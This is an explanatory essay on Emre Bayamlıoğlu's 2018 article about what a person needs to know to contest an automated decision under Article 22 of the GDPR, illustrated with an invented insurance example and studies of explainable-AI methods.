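# Emre Bayamlıoğlu's "Contesting Automated Decisions" (2018): what a person must know to challenge an automated decision

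## The article and the right it starts from

*Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018) is an article by the legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu about what a person must know to challenge an automated decision about them. Subtitled "A View of Transparency Implications", it appeared in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, volume 4, issue 4, pages 433 to 446. Bayamlıoğlu was then a researcher at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society in the Netherlands. Automated decisions include refusing a loan or raising an insurance premium when software scores the applicant and no employee weighs the case. Since May 2018, people in the European Union have had a right to contest many such decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR states this right in four words. Bayamlıoğlu asks what a person must be able to see to use it, and answers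 with four kinds of information about the decision, which do not include the algorithm's code. This account is based on the article's two published abstracts and a four-page chapter that sets out the same model, Bayamlıoğlu's *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions* (2018).

### Article 22, step by step

Under the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), the *data subject* is the person whose personal data an organisation processes and whom the decision concerns. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for the decision.

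Article 22 of the GDPR begins by giving data subjects a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only if there is a "decision", which the GDPR does not define, and no human played a meaningful part in it. Refusing someone a loan would have a significant enough effect to qualify, but recommending a film presumably would not.

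In a later article on the same right, *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlıoğlu (2021) observes that many controllers read that last condition narrowly, so that an employee's nominal involvement is enough to take a decision out of Article 22. The drafters of the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, had feared that such employees would give too much weight to software because its results looked objective, and would stop taking responsibility for the outcome.

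Paragraph 2 lifts the rule in three cases:

- The controller needs the decision in order to conclude or carry out a contract with the data subject.
- EU or national law authorises the decision, and that law contains its own safeguards.
- The data subject has explicitly consented.

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are necessary for the contract. As Bayamlıoğlu argues in the later article, a general appeal to efficiency does not make automation necessary, so a lender cannot rely on the exception merely because it is usually cheaper to let software decide. Paragraph 4 adds a restriction for sensitive data, such as data about health. The controller may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

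Paragraph 3 contains the right to contest. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must put suitable safeguards in place. At a minimum, the data subject must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view, and contest the decision. The 1995 directive had mentioned only arrangements for expressing a point of view, so human intervention and contestation were new.

The right to contest exists only where an exception permits the automated decision. If no exception applies, the data subject has a simpler complaint, that the controller should not have automated the decision. Paragraph 1 could be read as only a right to object, but the EU's Court of Justice has since read it as a prohibition. If a statute authorises the decision, paragraph 3 does not apply, and the data subject has to look for safeguards in that statute. Bayamlıoğlu expected this to produce uneven standards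 between public authorities and private companies, and noted that some member states had already given their public bodies a near-blanket exemption. Anyone considering a challenge therefore needs to know early which exception the controller is relying on.

Three other provisions of the GDPR require the controller to give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, along with its significance and the consequences the controller foresees. Under Article 13, the controller must volunteer this information when it collects data from the person. Article 14 imposes the same duty when the data came from somewhere else, such as a data broker. Article 15 lets the data subject ask for the information, as part of the general right of access to one's data. Custers and Heijne (2022), who study data law at Leiden University, call that right essential to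 exercising the data subject's other rights. Article 15 is also the provision most obviously suited to someone who has already been refused.

This is still the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The member states' first compromise text dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The member states have since agreed their negotiating position. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own when White reported on the matter in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026.

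### A right to an explanation?

None of these provisions contains the word "explanation", but in 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. Newspapers and government reports soon repeated versions of the claim. In 2017, three Oxford researchers, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, published the best-known rebuttal, *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*.

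They first separate two kinds of explanation. One covers how a system works in general, including what types of data it considers, how it sorts people and what its output is for. The other covers why it reached a specific decision about a specific person. Before a decision is made, a controller can normally explain only the general workings, but afterwards it can explain both. In their example, a lender can tell applicants in advance which kinds of data feed into a credit score and how the score may affect their interest rate. Once it has scored an applicant, it can also tell her what her score was, which of her data counted and how heavily. People who speak of a "right to explanation" usually mean an explanation of a specific decision.

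Wachter and colleagues then look for a legal basis for a right to explanation and find none that holds. Article 22(3) lists its safeguards, and an explanation is not among them. Only Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and a recital, as part of a law's preamble, can guide how people read the articles but creates no obligations of its own. The omission also looks deliberate, since an earlier draft of the GDPR had included a right to explanation. The duties to notify do not provide one either, because notice is given when data is collected, before there is an individual decision to explain. Article 15 is the harder case, because a data subject can invoke it after a decision has been made. Wachter and colleagues examine how countries and courts had applied the similar right in the 1995 directive, and conclude that Article 15, too, covers only the system's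 general functionality. They call what is left a "right to be informed".

They considered this a problem, warning that the GDPR risked being "toothless" and proposing changes to strengthen it. Their claim was about what legislators had enacted.

The argument about Recital 71 is hard to refute as a reading of the text. The reply to it relies instead on the right to contest a decision, which is in the binding articles. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant knows only that it refused. She can write back that she disagrees, and the bank can have an employee look at the file and reply that the refusal stands. She has formally contested the decision, but she could not point to a mistake, and the employee had no argument to answer. If the right to contest means more than this exchange of letters, it presupposes that she understands something about how the bank reached its decision.

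State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) adopt this view, drawing on Bayamlıoğlu, in *The explanation dialogues*, a study in which legal experts were shown machine-generated explanations of a credit decision. They write that a right to an explanation "seems to be a prerequisite" for the right to contest. This is a premise of their study, so the experts' answers do not confirm it. Whether it is correct depends on how Article 22 should be interpreted.

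In the 2018 chapter, Bayamlıoğlu takes up the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's idea of "actionable transparency", meaning transparency that helps a person enforce a right effectively in practice. On that approach, what contesting a decision requires matters more than whether the GDPR contains a free-standing right to explanation. The later article makes the legal side explicit, calling the right to contest the "backbone" of the safeguards in Article 22. It also disagrees with Wachter and colleagues on a narrower point. They had suggested that a data subject who has obtained human review or had a say need not always be able to bring a further legal challenge, depending on its cost and chance of success. Bayamlıoğlu replies that a low chance of success is no reason to disregard the right that the other safeguards are meant to serve.

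The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. One can hold that the GDPR grants no general right to an explanation of every automated decision, and also that one of the rights it does grant is useless without information about the individual case. The reply alone does not establish how much the applicant must understand. State and colleagues note that neither the GDPR nor the official guidelines on it specify the content or form of the right to contest. The guidelines, from a body of EU data protection authorities called the Article 29 Working Party, do give an example in which a lender that rejects an application because of a credit score must be able to explain the score and the rationale behind it. France and Hungary went further and wrote a right to explanation into national law, and the EU's AI Act now contains one for decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems.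 Under the GDPR alone, someone still has to work out what a challenge requires, starting with the obstacles to it.

### Three informational asymmetries

In the longer of the two abstracts of *Contesting Automated Decisions*, Bayamlıoğlu sorts these obstacles into three *informational asymmetries*, gaps between what the controller knows or could know about a decision and what the data subject can know. All three arise from machine learning. A machine-learning model represents each person as a set of *features* (variables such as age or an inferred eating habit) and finds statistical relationships in past data between those features and the outcome it has to predict.

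Opacity is the familiar problem. The data subject sees only the result, a condition the chapter calls "mental invisibility". This is partly because controllers choose to withhold information and partly because of how models are built. When a model draws on a great many variables, developers commonly select among them and combine them into new, more compact features, which can lose their physical meaning. Nobody may then be able to say how the output relates to any particular fact about the person. The controller is still better placed than the data subject, because it has the model and the data and can run tests on them.

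Bayamlıoğlu's second asymmetry consists of epistemological flaws, described in the abstract as "spurious or weak causation". A model needs only a correlation that holds in its data, even if the correlation makes no sense. Bayamlıoğlu asks readers to imagine a health insurer that uses spelling mistakes to predict whether someone is overweight, and a lender that uses the length of a social media screen name to score credit, but cites no insurer or lender that did either. Most people would find a link between eating habits and health risk plausible without seeing any data, but they have no similar reason to expect a link between spelling and weight. That link might be a coincidence of the data set, or a third factor, such as schooling or income, might affect both. It might also hold on average but not for a particular applicant.

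The GDPR gives the applicant a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that doesn't help her because the data are accurate and she did make the spelling mistakes. She would need to challenge the insurer's inference from spelling to weight, which she can do only if she knows the insurer made it. Even then, the insurer can answer that a correlation can predict well without a causal explanation. The dispute would then be over whether such a prediction is an acceptable reason to charge a person more.

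The remaining asymmetry is biased processes, which are only named in the abstracts. In the chapter, Bayamlıoğlu raises one source of bias by asking whether the data used to develop the model are representative of the person it is used to judge. A model built mostly on one kind of applicant may work badly for another. Bias seldom shows in a single case, and the data subject knows only her own result. To see a pattern, she would need to compare many people's results, which the controller holds.

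Publishing the algorithm would help an expert somewhat, mostly by reducing secrecy. In machine learning, the code largely describes a general procedure for learning from data, while the behaviour that affects the applicant comes from what the model learned. With the learned parameters as well, an expert could perhaps establish that spelling counted against the applicant. But the expert could not tell from them whether the connection between spelling and weight is genuine, or whom the training data left out. The expert also might not be able to tell at what level of risk the insurer raises the premium, who chose that level and why, or which other companies receive the result.

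Bayamlıoğlu therefore concludes in the journal's abstract that effective contestation requires things "far beyond the mere disclosure of algorithms". Bayamlıoğlu proposes to examine an automated system primarily by its *normativity*, the rules and value choices that determine what counts as relevant and what follows from it, and only secondarily by its mechanism. Similarly, a person who appeals against a tax assessment asks which facts the official relied on and which rule turned them into a bill, not how the official's brain works. The four kinds of information answer the same questions about an automated decision, and also cover where else its effects reach and who is responsible for it.

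## What to ask for: four kinds of information

Bayamlıoğlu recasts an automated decision as rules applied to facts, in the general form "if conditions 1, 2 and 3 hold, then this outcome follows", and calls this description a *rule-based model*. To challenge the decision, a data subject asks for whatever she needs to check each condition and the step from the conditions to the outcome.

The name is slightly misleading because programmers usually call software rule-based when a person wrote its rules by hand. The systems Bayamlıoğlu has in mind learned from data and may contain no written rules. The rules are part of a reconstruction that someone makes afterwards, which Bayamlıoğlu writes should make the decision "verifiable, interpretable, and thereby contestable".

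Parts of the idea are older. In *Addressing the obscurity of data clouds* (2008), Ronald Leenes, later a co-author of Bayamlıoğlu's, wrote that people judged by a profile need to see both the relevant data and the rules or heuristics behind the inferences, so that they can check the inferences and perhaps get an unjust judgement corrected. The data alone are not enough because facts by themselves give nobody a reason to act, a point Bayamlıoğlu takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Authority of Law* (1979). For example, a customer's search for deep-fryers is not in itself a reason for an insurer to charge her more. If the insurer raises her premium because of the search, it is applying a rule that connects the two, and she can ask what the rule is and who defends it.

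Bayamlıoğlu presents the chapter as a follow-up to Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017), which argues that automated decisions always contain assumptions that reasonable people can dispute. Some are epistemic and concern what one can know from the data, such as whether it matters that a model cannot tell causation from correlation. Others are normative and concern how to treat people. Binns gives the example of judging an individual by other people's past behaviour, which may or may not be fair depending on the circumstances. Under Hildebrandt's actionable transparency, the data subject needs to ask only about the assumptions she can use in a challenge.

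### A health insurer's decision

The chapter's main illustration is a health insurer that takes a customer's search for deep-fryers as a sign that she eats deep-fried food, and classifies her as risky. It contains no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Everything else the insurer knows about the customer gives her a risk score of 0.61. The search adds 0.11, which brings her to 0.72. The insurer charges 20% more to anyone who scores 0.70 or above. Written as rules, the decision looks like this:

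1. If a customer has searched for deep-fryers, she eats deep-fried food.
2. If she eats deep-fried food, her risk score goes up by 0.11.
3. If her risk score is 0.70 or more, her premium goes up by 20%.

All she has received is a letter about the 20%. (The example assumes a model that adds up separate contributions. In many models the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the sum would be harder to write down.)

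### The features and their weights

According to Bayamlıoğlu, any challenge starts with knowing what information about the world the system relies on. In machine learning, this means the features, which the chapter calls "decisional cues", and the weight given to each. Some features simply describe a person, such as age, height and weight. Developers construct others from more scattered data. The chapter's examples include a person's educational level, whether she speaks a dialect, and how intimate two people on a phone call are.

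The customer should ask for the features as the model used them. She knows her own age, but she can't know that the insurer keeps a variable for fried food, because no form asked her about it. A copy of her data might not help much. If the insurer sent her whole search history, the search for deep-fryers would be one of thousands, with nothing to show that it had cost her money.

With that list, she can make the simplest objection, that a fact is wrong. Perhaps her son made the search on a shared laptop. She can also ask whether the insurer was allowed to use the feature. If an inferred eating habit counts as health data, the stricter conditions of Article 22(4) apply.

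She can use the weights to work out which facts are worth disputing. Her score is 0.02 above the point where the surcharge starts. Suppose the insurer also has her age wrong, and the mistake added 0.01. Correcting it would leave her at 0.71, and she would pay the same premium. Only an error that added more than 0.02 can change the result on its own, and the search added well over that.

A list of the features a model uses also shows what the model leaves out. A person may have excellent blood pressure, but if an insurer's model has no variable for blood pressure, it cannot count in her favour. Hildebrandt, in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, makes the broader claim that privacy must protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about a person. Bayamlıoğlu's approach is narrower and more practical. The chapter treats data as input constructed for making a decision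 and leaves aside how much insight it gives into the person, so the challenge concerns what the insurer put into the calculation.

### The normativity: two grounds of challenge

Even if the facts are right and she did search for deep-fryers, the data subject can still object to the rules. In the article's abstract, Bayamlıoğlu places the system's normativity at two levels, inference and decision, and in the chapter each level gives her a separate ground of challenge. She can argue that the inference about her is unsound or that her score should not lead to this consequence.

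The challenge to the inference concerns how developers chose and constructed the features. Bayamlıoğlu asks whether an inference is "sufficiently informative and causally reliable for the given purpose". A search for deep-fryers is weak evidence that someone eats fried food, because they may be buying a present or replacing a broken fryer at work. That inference is good enough for advertising, since a shop loses almost nothing by showing a deep-fryer advertisement to someone who never eats chips, but it may not be good enough for raising somebody's insurance premium. This is also why Bayamlıoğlu counts the construction of features as normative, although it looks purely technical. Whoever builds a feature adopts a rule about what counts as evidence of what.

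To make this objection, she needs to know that the developers inferred her eating habit from a search, how they inferred it, and what evidence they had. She could ask, for instance, whether anyone checked how many people who search for deep-fryers eat a lot of fried food. She would do better to challenge rule 1, since the link in rule 2 between eating habits and health risk is much easier to defend.

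She can argue that the inference is false in her case and offer proof that she bought the fryer for her brother, which the insurer can concede without changing anything for its other customers. Or she can argue that the inference is bad for everybody, which requires evidence about other people and gives the insurer much more to lose. Bayamlıoğlu allows for the broader challenge, since the chapter allows scrutiny of how features are selected and constructed as well as whether the result is accurate. Hildebrandt goes further in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*, an article about software that predicts legal outcomes. It proposes "agonistic machine learning", under which developers, lawyers and the people subject to the decisions would have to build adversarial questioning into the design of the system.

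The insurer can drop rule 1 and rely on the correlation alone, as it could with the spelling mistakes. It then doesn't matter that she was looking for a present for her brother. But the insurer now has to defend a different rule, "if a customer has searched for deep-fryers, add 0.11", and explain why she should pay for what other people with similar searches do. She can't answer the insurer properly until she knows which rule it is using.

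In challenging the consequence, she can accept that 0.72 is a good estimate of her risk and still object to what the insurer did with it. Bayamlıoğlu uses the term *decisional norms* for the rules that turn a model's output into a consequence for a person. For a loan, Bayamlıoğlu asks what score would be enough to get one, "and most importantly why".

She can then ask why the threshold is 0.70. A lower threshold would surcharge more of the customers who will turn out to be expensive, but also more of those who will not. The insurer can use statistics to estimate roughly how many of each to expect, but it still has to decide how many healthy people it is acceptable to overcharge in order to catch one expensive one. She can also ask what the 20% surcharge is for, since it might cover the extra cost the insurer expects from people above the threshold or be meant to drive them away, and why someone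 who scores 0.95 pays the same surcharge as she does. These questions concern what Bayamlıoğlu describes as the goals and values encoded in the system, and the justifications for them.

In Binns's example of a proper answer, a bank that has refused a loan might explain where its data came from, defend its modelling assumptions, state its rates of false positives and false negatives, and argue that its thresholds are reasonable. It might also describe any measures it took to stop the model from giving higher risk scores to groups that have suffered discrimination.

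Sometimes no person chose the threshold directly. Bayamlioglu and Leenes (2018), in *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making*, observe that automated systems in the public sector traditionally applied norms that people had consciously designed, but that data science increasingly produces the norms too. An insurer could similarly have used software to find the most profitable threshold. Asking why the threshold is 0.70 would then reveal little. It would be more useful to ask what the software was set to maximise, because a person did choose that.

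The objections differ in what they would change and in what she has to know to make them:

| Objection | Effect if it succeeds | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| "I never made that search." | The 0.11 goes. Her score is 0.61 and there is no surcharge. | That the search is among her features, and where the record came from |
| "The search doesn't show that I eat fried food." | The 0.11 goes, with the same result. | How the insurer got from the search to the eating habit, and on what evidence |
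| "The search counts for too much." | The 0.11 shrinks. Anything under 0.09 puts her below 0.70. | The weight of the feature, and how the model arrived at it |
| "The threshold is too low." | Her score stays at 0.72. She escapes the surcharge if the threshold moves above that. | The threshold, and the reasons for it |
| "20% is too much." | She still pays a surcharge, but a smaller one. | How the insurer set the 20%, and what it is for |

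She can use several at once, as lawyers do. For example, she can argue that the inference is unsound and that, even if it is sound, the surcharge is out of proportion.

The objections to the threshold and the 20% are harder to win on argument alone, because the customer may reject the insurer's reasons even if it gives them in full. Binns argues that accountability becomes a formality if the decision-maker's standards always prevail, but that if the affected person's standards always prevail, even an accurate and responsible system can be defeated by an objection few others share. Binns's solution is *public reason*, the idea from political philosophy that people who exercise power must justify it by principles all reasonable people could accept. This suggests arguing from something the insurer can hardly reject, such as equal treatment or its own stated purpose for the surcharge, because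 the customer is unlikely to succeed by saying only that she finds the decision unfair.

### The context and further consequences

Bayamlıoğlu thinks the data subject also has to know where the decision starts and ends, and whether the system exchanges data with others. In the insurance example, a search engine or shopping site presumably recorded the customer's search for deep-fryers for its own reasons. The insurer might then pass the 0.72 on to a life insurer, or use it again when she applies for travel cover.

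This information supports objections that have little to do with whether the score is right. She can argue that a shop collected the data to recommend kitchen equipment, so an insurer should not use it to set her health premium. She can also object to the life insurer receiving the score at all. Even if she wins and the health insurer withdraws the surcharge, she needs to know about the life insurer, because the 0.72 may remain in its files and harm her in the same way again.

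Here she can cite specific provisions of the GDPR. Article 15 entitles her to learn the recipients of her data, or at least the categories of recipient, and any available information about the source if the data did not come from her. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

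Under this heading, Bayamlıoğlu also says that the data subject must be able to learn why a different decision was not made, and treats this as the most important item. The chapter cites work on explanation by the computer scientist Tim Miller and the philosopher Peter Lipton. When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on which one. If the customer asks why she did not get the standard premium, the useful answer is the search, because without it she would have scored 0.61. If she asks why she did not get a 5% surcharge, the search is almost irrelevant, and the insurer has to explain how it set the 20%. If she asks only "why?", the insurer can choose the comparison, so she should name the result she thinks she ought to have had.

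### The responsible actors

Several parties may share responsibility for this decision. Bayamlıoğlu includes data brokers, the designers and programmers who build the system, the firms that run it or supply services for it, its clients in government and business, and the regulators. Their interests overlap in places and conflict in others. Bayamlıoğlu calls the model "incomplete" without a map of who is responsible for which part.

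In the example, suppose a broker sold the record of the search, an analytics company built the scoring model, and the insurer itself set the 0.70 threshold and the 20% surcharge. If her son made the search, the broker's record is wrong. If the search is poor evidence of what she eats, the analytics company made that inference and has any tests of it. As the controller, the insurer is responsible for the whole decision, so she can send her challenge there. But its staff could easily reply that the score comes from a supplier, and she can reject that answer more easily if she knows what each company did.

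Bayamlıoğlu also wants to know the interests behind a decision, which can show where to look for weaknesses. If the analytics company's fee depends on how many risky customers it finds, it has a reason to count more things as signs of risk. That is a good reason to ask who tested the company's inference, though it doesn't prove the inference wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people facing such decisions want this information themselves. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes, about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Among other things, they wanted responsibility to be attributed appropriately. Interviews with so few people about one scenario cannot show how common this wish is, and the scenario came from the public sector, where citizens at least know which authority to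 write to. The interviewees also wanted help understanding the information and contesting the decision, which Bayamlıoğlu's four kinds of information would not provide. The insurance customer, too, might get a complete answer from her insurer and still need someone to go through it with her.

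## How to judge whether the information is enough

Suppose the insurer answers the customer's letter. It lists the features, explains how it got from a search to an eating habit, and gives its reasons for the 0.70 threshold. She still has to decide whether the answer is good enough. Bayamlıoğlu ends the chapter with four questions that she could use for this:

1. Do the training data represent the data subject? If not, how much does the mismatch matter, given the decision's purpose, its impact and the rules that apply to it?
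2. Starting from the features and their weights, can the controller justify the consequences with legally, ethically and socially acceptable reasons?
3. Has the controller interpreted and used the results in line with the system's declared purposes?
4. Does the data subject know how to contest the decision, and who is liable if the information is insufficient?

If the insurer trained its model on customers aged 25 to 50 and she is 68, the answer to the first question is probably no, and the mismatch matters more for a premium than for an advertisement. The third question is about purpose limitation, the GDPR principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. An insurer that told customers it scored them to offer health advice would struggle to justify using the scores to set premiums. The fourth is the easiest to check, because she only has to read the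 letter.

The second question is the hardest because a reason can be legal and still seem unacceptable to most people, and Bayamlıoğlu does not specify whose acceptance counts. Binns's idea of public reason is one way to decide this.

Bayamlıoğlu writes that if those responsible fail to meet these requirements, their decisions may count as "per se unlawful", or as ethically questionable where they violate no legal norm. This would make the customer's task much easier, because she would only have to show that the insurer could not answer, not that her score was wrong. But the chapter bases this claim on a 2016 essay by Hildebrandt and cites no GDPR provision or judgment that attaches this consequence to all four questions. An insurer that uses data for an incompatible purpose does breach the GDPR, whatever the score, but it is much less clear which rule it breaks by training its model on data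 about the wrong people.

### Why the controller may be unable to answer, or unwilling

In theory, Bayamlıoğlu writes, any decision presented as rational can be broken down into the rules it followed and their order. But those rules can be hard to contest when they use constructed features that have lost their physical meaning. Suppose the insurer's developers compressed 400 browsing variables into twelve features, and the seventh mixes deep-fryer searches with late-night shopping and sixty other things. The rule that cost the customer money is now "if feature seven is above 1.3, add 0.11". Even if the insurer discloses this rule accurately and in full, she has nothing to dispute, because feature seven doesn't correspond to any particular thing she did. The insurer would also struggle to give an acceptable reason for the rule. Bayamlıoğlu expects the problem to be worst with deep learning,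 in which models build their own features through many layers of computation, because nobody designed these systems to be assessed this way.

The article's longer abstract also names economic and legal obstacles but does not describe them. Two possible examples come from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), who observe that decision-makers often have little incentive to give people evidence for a challenge, and that answering every submission could be expensive. They reply that if a controller cannot support challenges properly, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

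One legal obstacle is secrecy. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property. State and colleagues report that, under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, controllers may not refuse to provide information on this ground. How much they may withhold is still very much open to argument.

### Nine legal experts and a rejected loan

If the controller is willing, it will probably use *explainable AI* (XAI), techniques for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a certain output. State and colleagues studied whether legal experts found such explanations useful under the GDPR.

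They invented a bank that scores loan applicants with a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. They trained it on real German credit data, with an accuracy of 0.815. The bank refuses anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more. The experts answered as if they were the bank's in-house legal consultant. Each saw one explanation of the model as a whole and two of three kinds of explanation for an individual customer. They did this for two customers, one the model had correctly rejected as high-risk and one it had rejected by mistake.

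The explanation methods SHAP, DICE and LORE overlap with parts of what Bayamlıoğlu asks for. SHAP assigns each feature a positive or negative contribution to the result, either for one person (local) or averaged over many (global). DICE lists similar imaginary applicants who would have got a different result. LORE gives one if-then rule that fits the decision and another that would have led to the opposite decision.

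| Explanation | Experts who assessed it | Good enough to contest the decision? | Good enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DICE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly split between "no" and undecided | Opinions varied |

Overall, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. After seeing global SHAP, one thought it impossible to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". Another, looking at local SHAP, said customers would at least know where to inquire further. In the interviews, two experts pressed for a justification of the decision as well as an explanation of how the model had reached it, which is close to Bayamlıoğlu's second question. The experts' answers did not noticeably differ depending on whether the model had been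 right about the customer.

This evidence is thin, because State and colleagues contacted around thirty experts through their own professional networks and got only nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, mostly with academics. They acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They also told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, which a real customer cannot do. Only four people judged LORE, so the result would have been different if one of them had changed their mind. The study also did not test Bayamlıoğlu's full model, since the bank did not justify its threshold or identify who had built what. The study gives some reason to doubt that a controller can satisfy the right to contest by sending out the output of a standard XAI tool, but it is unknown whether all four kinds of information would have satisfied the same experts.

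DICE's mixed result makes sense. One expert pointed out that DICE lets customers check that the bank entered their data correctly. Another could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

### "You would have got the loan if..."

DICE produces *counterfactual explanations*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to avoid the dispute over the right to explanation. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her the loan if she earned £45,000.

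A counterfactual explanation identifies some variables and their values, and gives other values that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the smallest change may involve something a person cannot alter.

Counterfactual explanations mainly help someone contesting a decision to find wrong data. The GDPR does not require the controller to tell people which records influenced the decision, so without such an explanation they might have to check tens of thousands of items. An applicant who is told that the decision relied on an income of £30,000, but who earns £46,000, knows immediately what to complain about. The controller can give this explanation without revealing its code or anyone else's data. Wachter and colleagues note that the 1995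 directive generally did not require controllers to disclose their weights or full set of variables, which are the first things Bayamlıoğlu wants disclosed, and they expected the GDPR to be similar.

In the insurance case, the counterfactual would be "without the search for deep-fryers, you would have paid the standard premium", which answers Bayamlıoğlu's question of why the insurer did not decide differently. This is probably enough if the customer's son made the search. If she made it herself, she needs the insurer's evidence that searching predicts eating and its reasons for the 0.70, which the counterfactual does not include. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual is a minimal form of explanation and provides no statistical evidence about fairness or racial bias, so it could not settle Bayamlıoğlu's first question either.

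How much information is enough depends partly on what the controller has to do after a challenge, which Article 22(3) leaves open. If an employee ignores the model and decides the case afresh, no explanation of the old decision makes a practical difference, and the applicant loses the protection of Article 22 because a human made the new decision. Explanations matter if the employee takes the model's result into account, or checks the inputs and runs the model again.

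### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues object that counterfactuals are better suited to *recourse*, which means getting a better decision later, than to contesting a decision already made. Telling an applicant that she would qualify at £45,000 helps her get a loan later, but it takes for granted that the refusal was right, which is what she has to disprove to contest it.

They define a correct decision in two ways. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the decision-maker cares about, such as whether she will repay, which nobody can observe when she applies. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability of repayment for someone with her features. If p(x) is that probability and τ is the bank's threshold, the bank should approve her when p(x) > τ. In practice, the bank has only an estimate of p and a record of her features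 that may contain mistakes.

Their most striking example comes from a model they trained on German credit records. It rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. Hardly anyone would expect a person to become a better risk by borrowing 38 more. (They chose the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual, and deliberately used an overfitted model with an accuracy of only 68%, so this tells us nothing about how often such things happen.)

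If the two requests deserve the same answer, the model must have decided one of them wrongly, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. The different answers may therefore be a weaker ground for a challenge than they seem.

A slightly adapted version of one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. Suppose a single feature x runs from 0 to 1, and a person's true probability of repaying equals x. The bank approves anyone above 0.5. For values of x below 0.5, its faulty model doubles the true probability:

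- An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40. The bank refuses her, which is correct, since her true probability is 0.20.
- An applicant with x = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52. The bank approves her, which is wrong, since her true probability is 0.26.

The first applicant learns from a truthful counterfactual that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She can fairly complain that the bank treated two similar people differently. But if the bank fixes its model, the other applicant loses her loan and the first still does not get one. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that some decision in the neighbourhood of the person's case is epistemically incorrect, though not necessarily the person's own.

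They prove similar results for two other popular methods, Anchors and LIME. Anchors looks for conditions sufficient to determine the model's decision in nearby cases. If those conditions conflict with a sound human rule, this again shows only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby. LIME approximates the model around one person with a simple weighted sum. If a feature's weight points in the wrong direction and the approximation is close enough, this shows only that some probability estimate nearby is wrong, which need not change any decision.

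The argument is sound if the purpose of a challenge is to show that the result is wrong. In Bayamlıoğlu's challenge to the inference, however, the surcharge has no acceptable justification if the insurer cannot defend its use of the search, even if the customer happens to be expensive to insure. The absurd 38 also has some practical value, because a bank employee who sees it might well look at the file again. Freiesleben and colleagues allow that such errors can be a starting point.

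### Three stronger kinds of evidence

What would justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards? Freiesleben and colleagues propose three things.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random seed that starts the process. Different choices can yield models that perform about equally well overall but give different answers for the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. The correct decision is one or the other. If it is to approve, a model picked at random has a 0.70 chance of being wrong. If it is to refuse, the chance is 0.30. Nobody knows which, but either way it is at least the smaller of the two:

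chance of error ≥ min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

This is an estimate, because the 100 models are only a sample of those the bank could have trained. The theorem behind it assumes that the applicant's recorded features are correct and that the bank's model is a random draw from the equally good ones. If the bank had a good reason to prefer the model it used, the bound does not apply.

The 0.30 measures how unreliable it is to choose one of these models for a person like her, not the chance that the refusal she received is wrong. If refusing her was correct, the 30 approving models are the mistaken ones. A low figure does not guarantee accuracy either. If all 100 models refuse her, the bound is zero, but they were trained on the same data and may all be wrong about people whom those data left out. This evidence does not address that problem, so Bayamlıoğlu's question about representative data is still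 needed. However, a customer could receive every feature and weight in the insurer's model without learning that 30 equally good models would have approved her.

**Wrong feature values.** If the applicant can prove that the bank recorded something incorrectly, and the model would approve her with the right value, the decision should change. The bank could object only by questioning its own model. To find out whether an error matters, she needs to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. The insurance customer could enter her correct age, see that she would still pay the surcharge, and avoid contesting an error that made no difference. She wouldn't need to see the weights, so this access might be a useful compromise with an insurer that wants to keep its model secret. But enough queries could also reveal how the model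 works.

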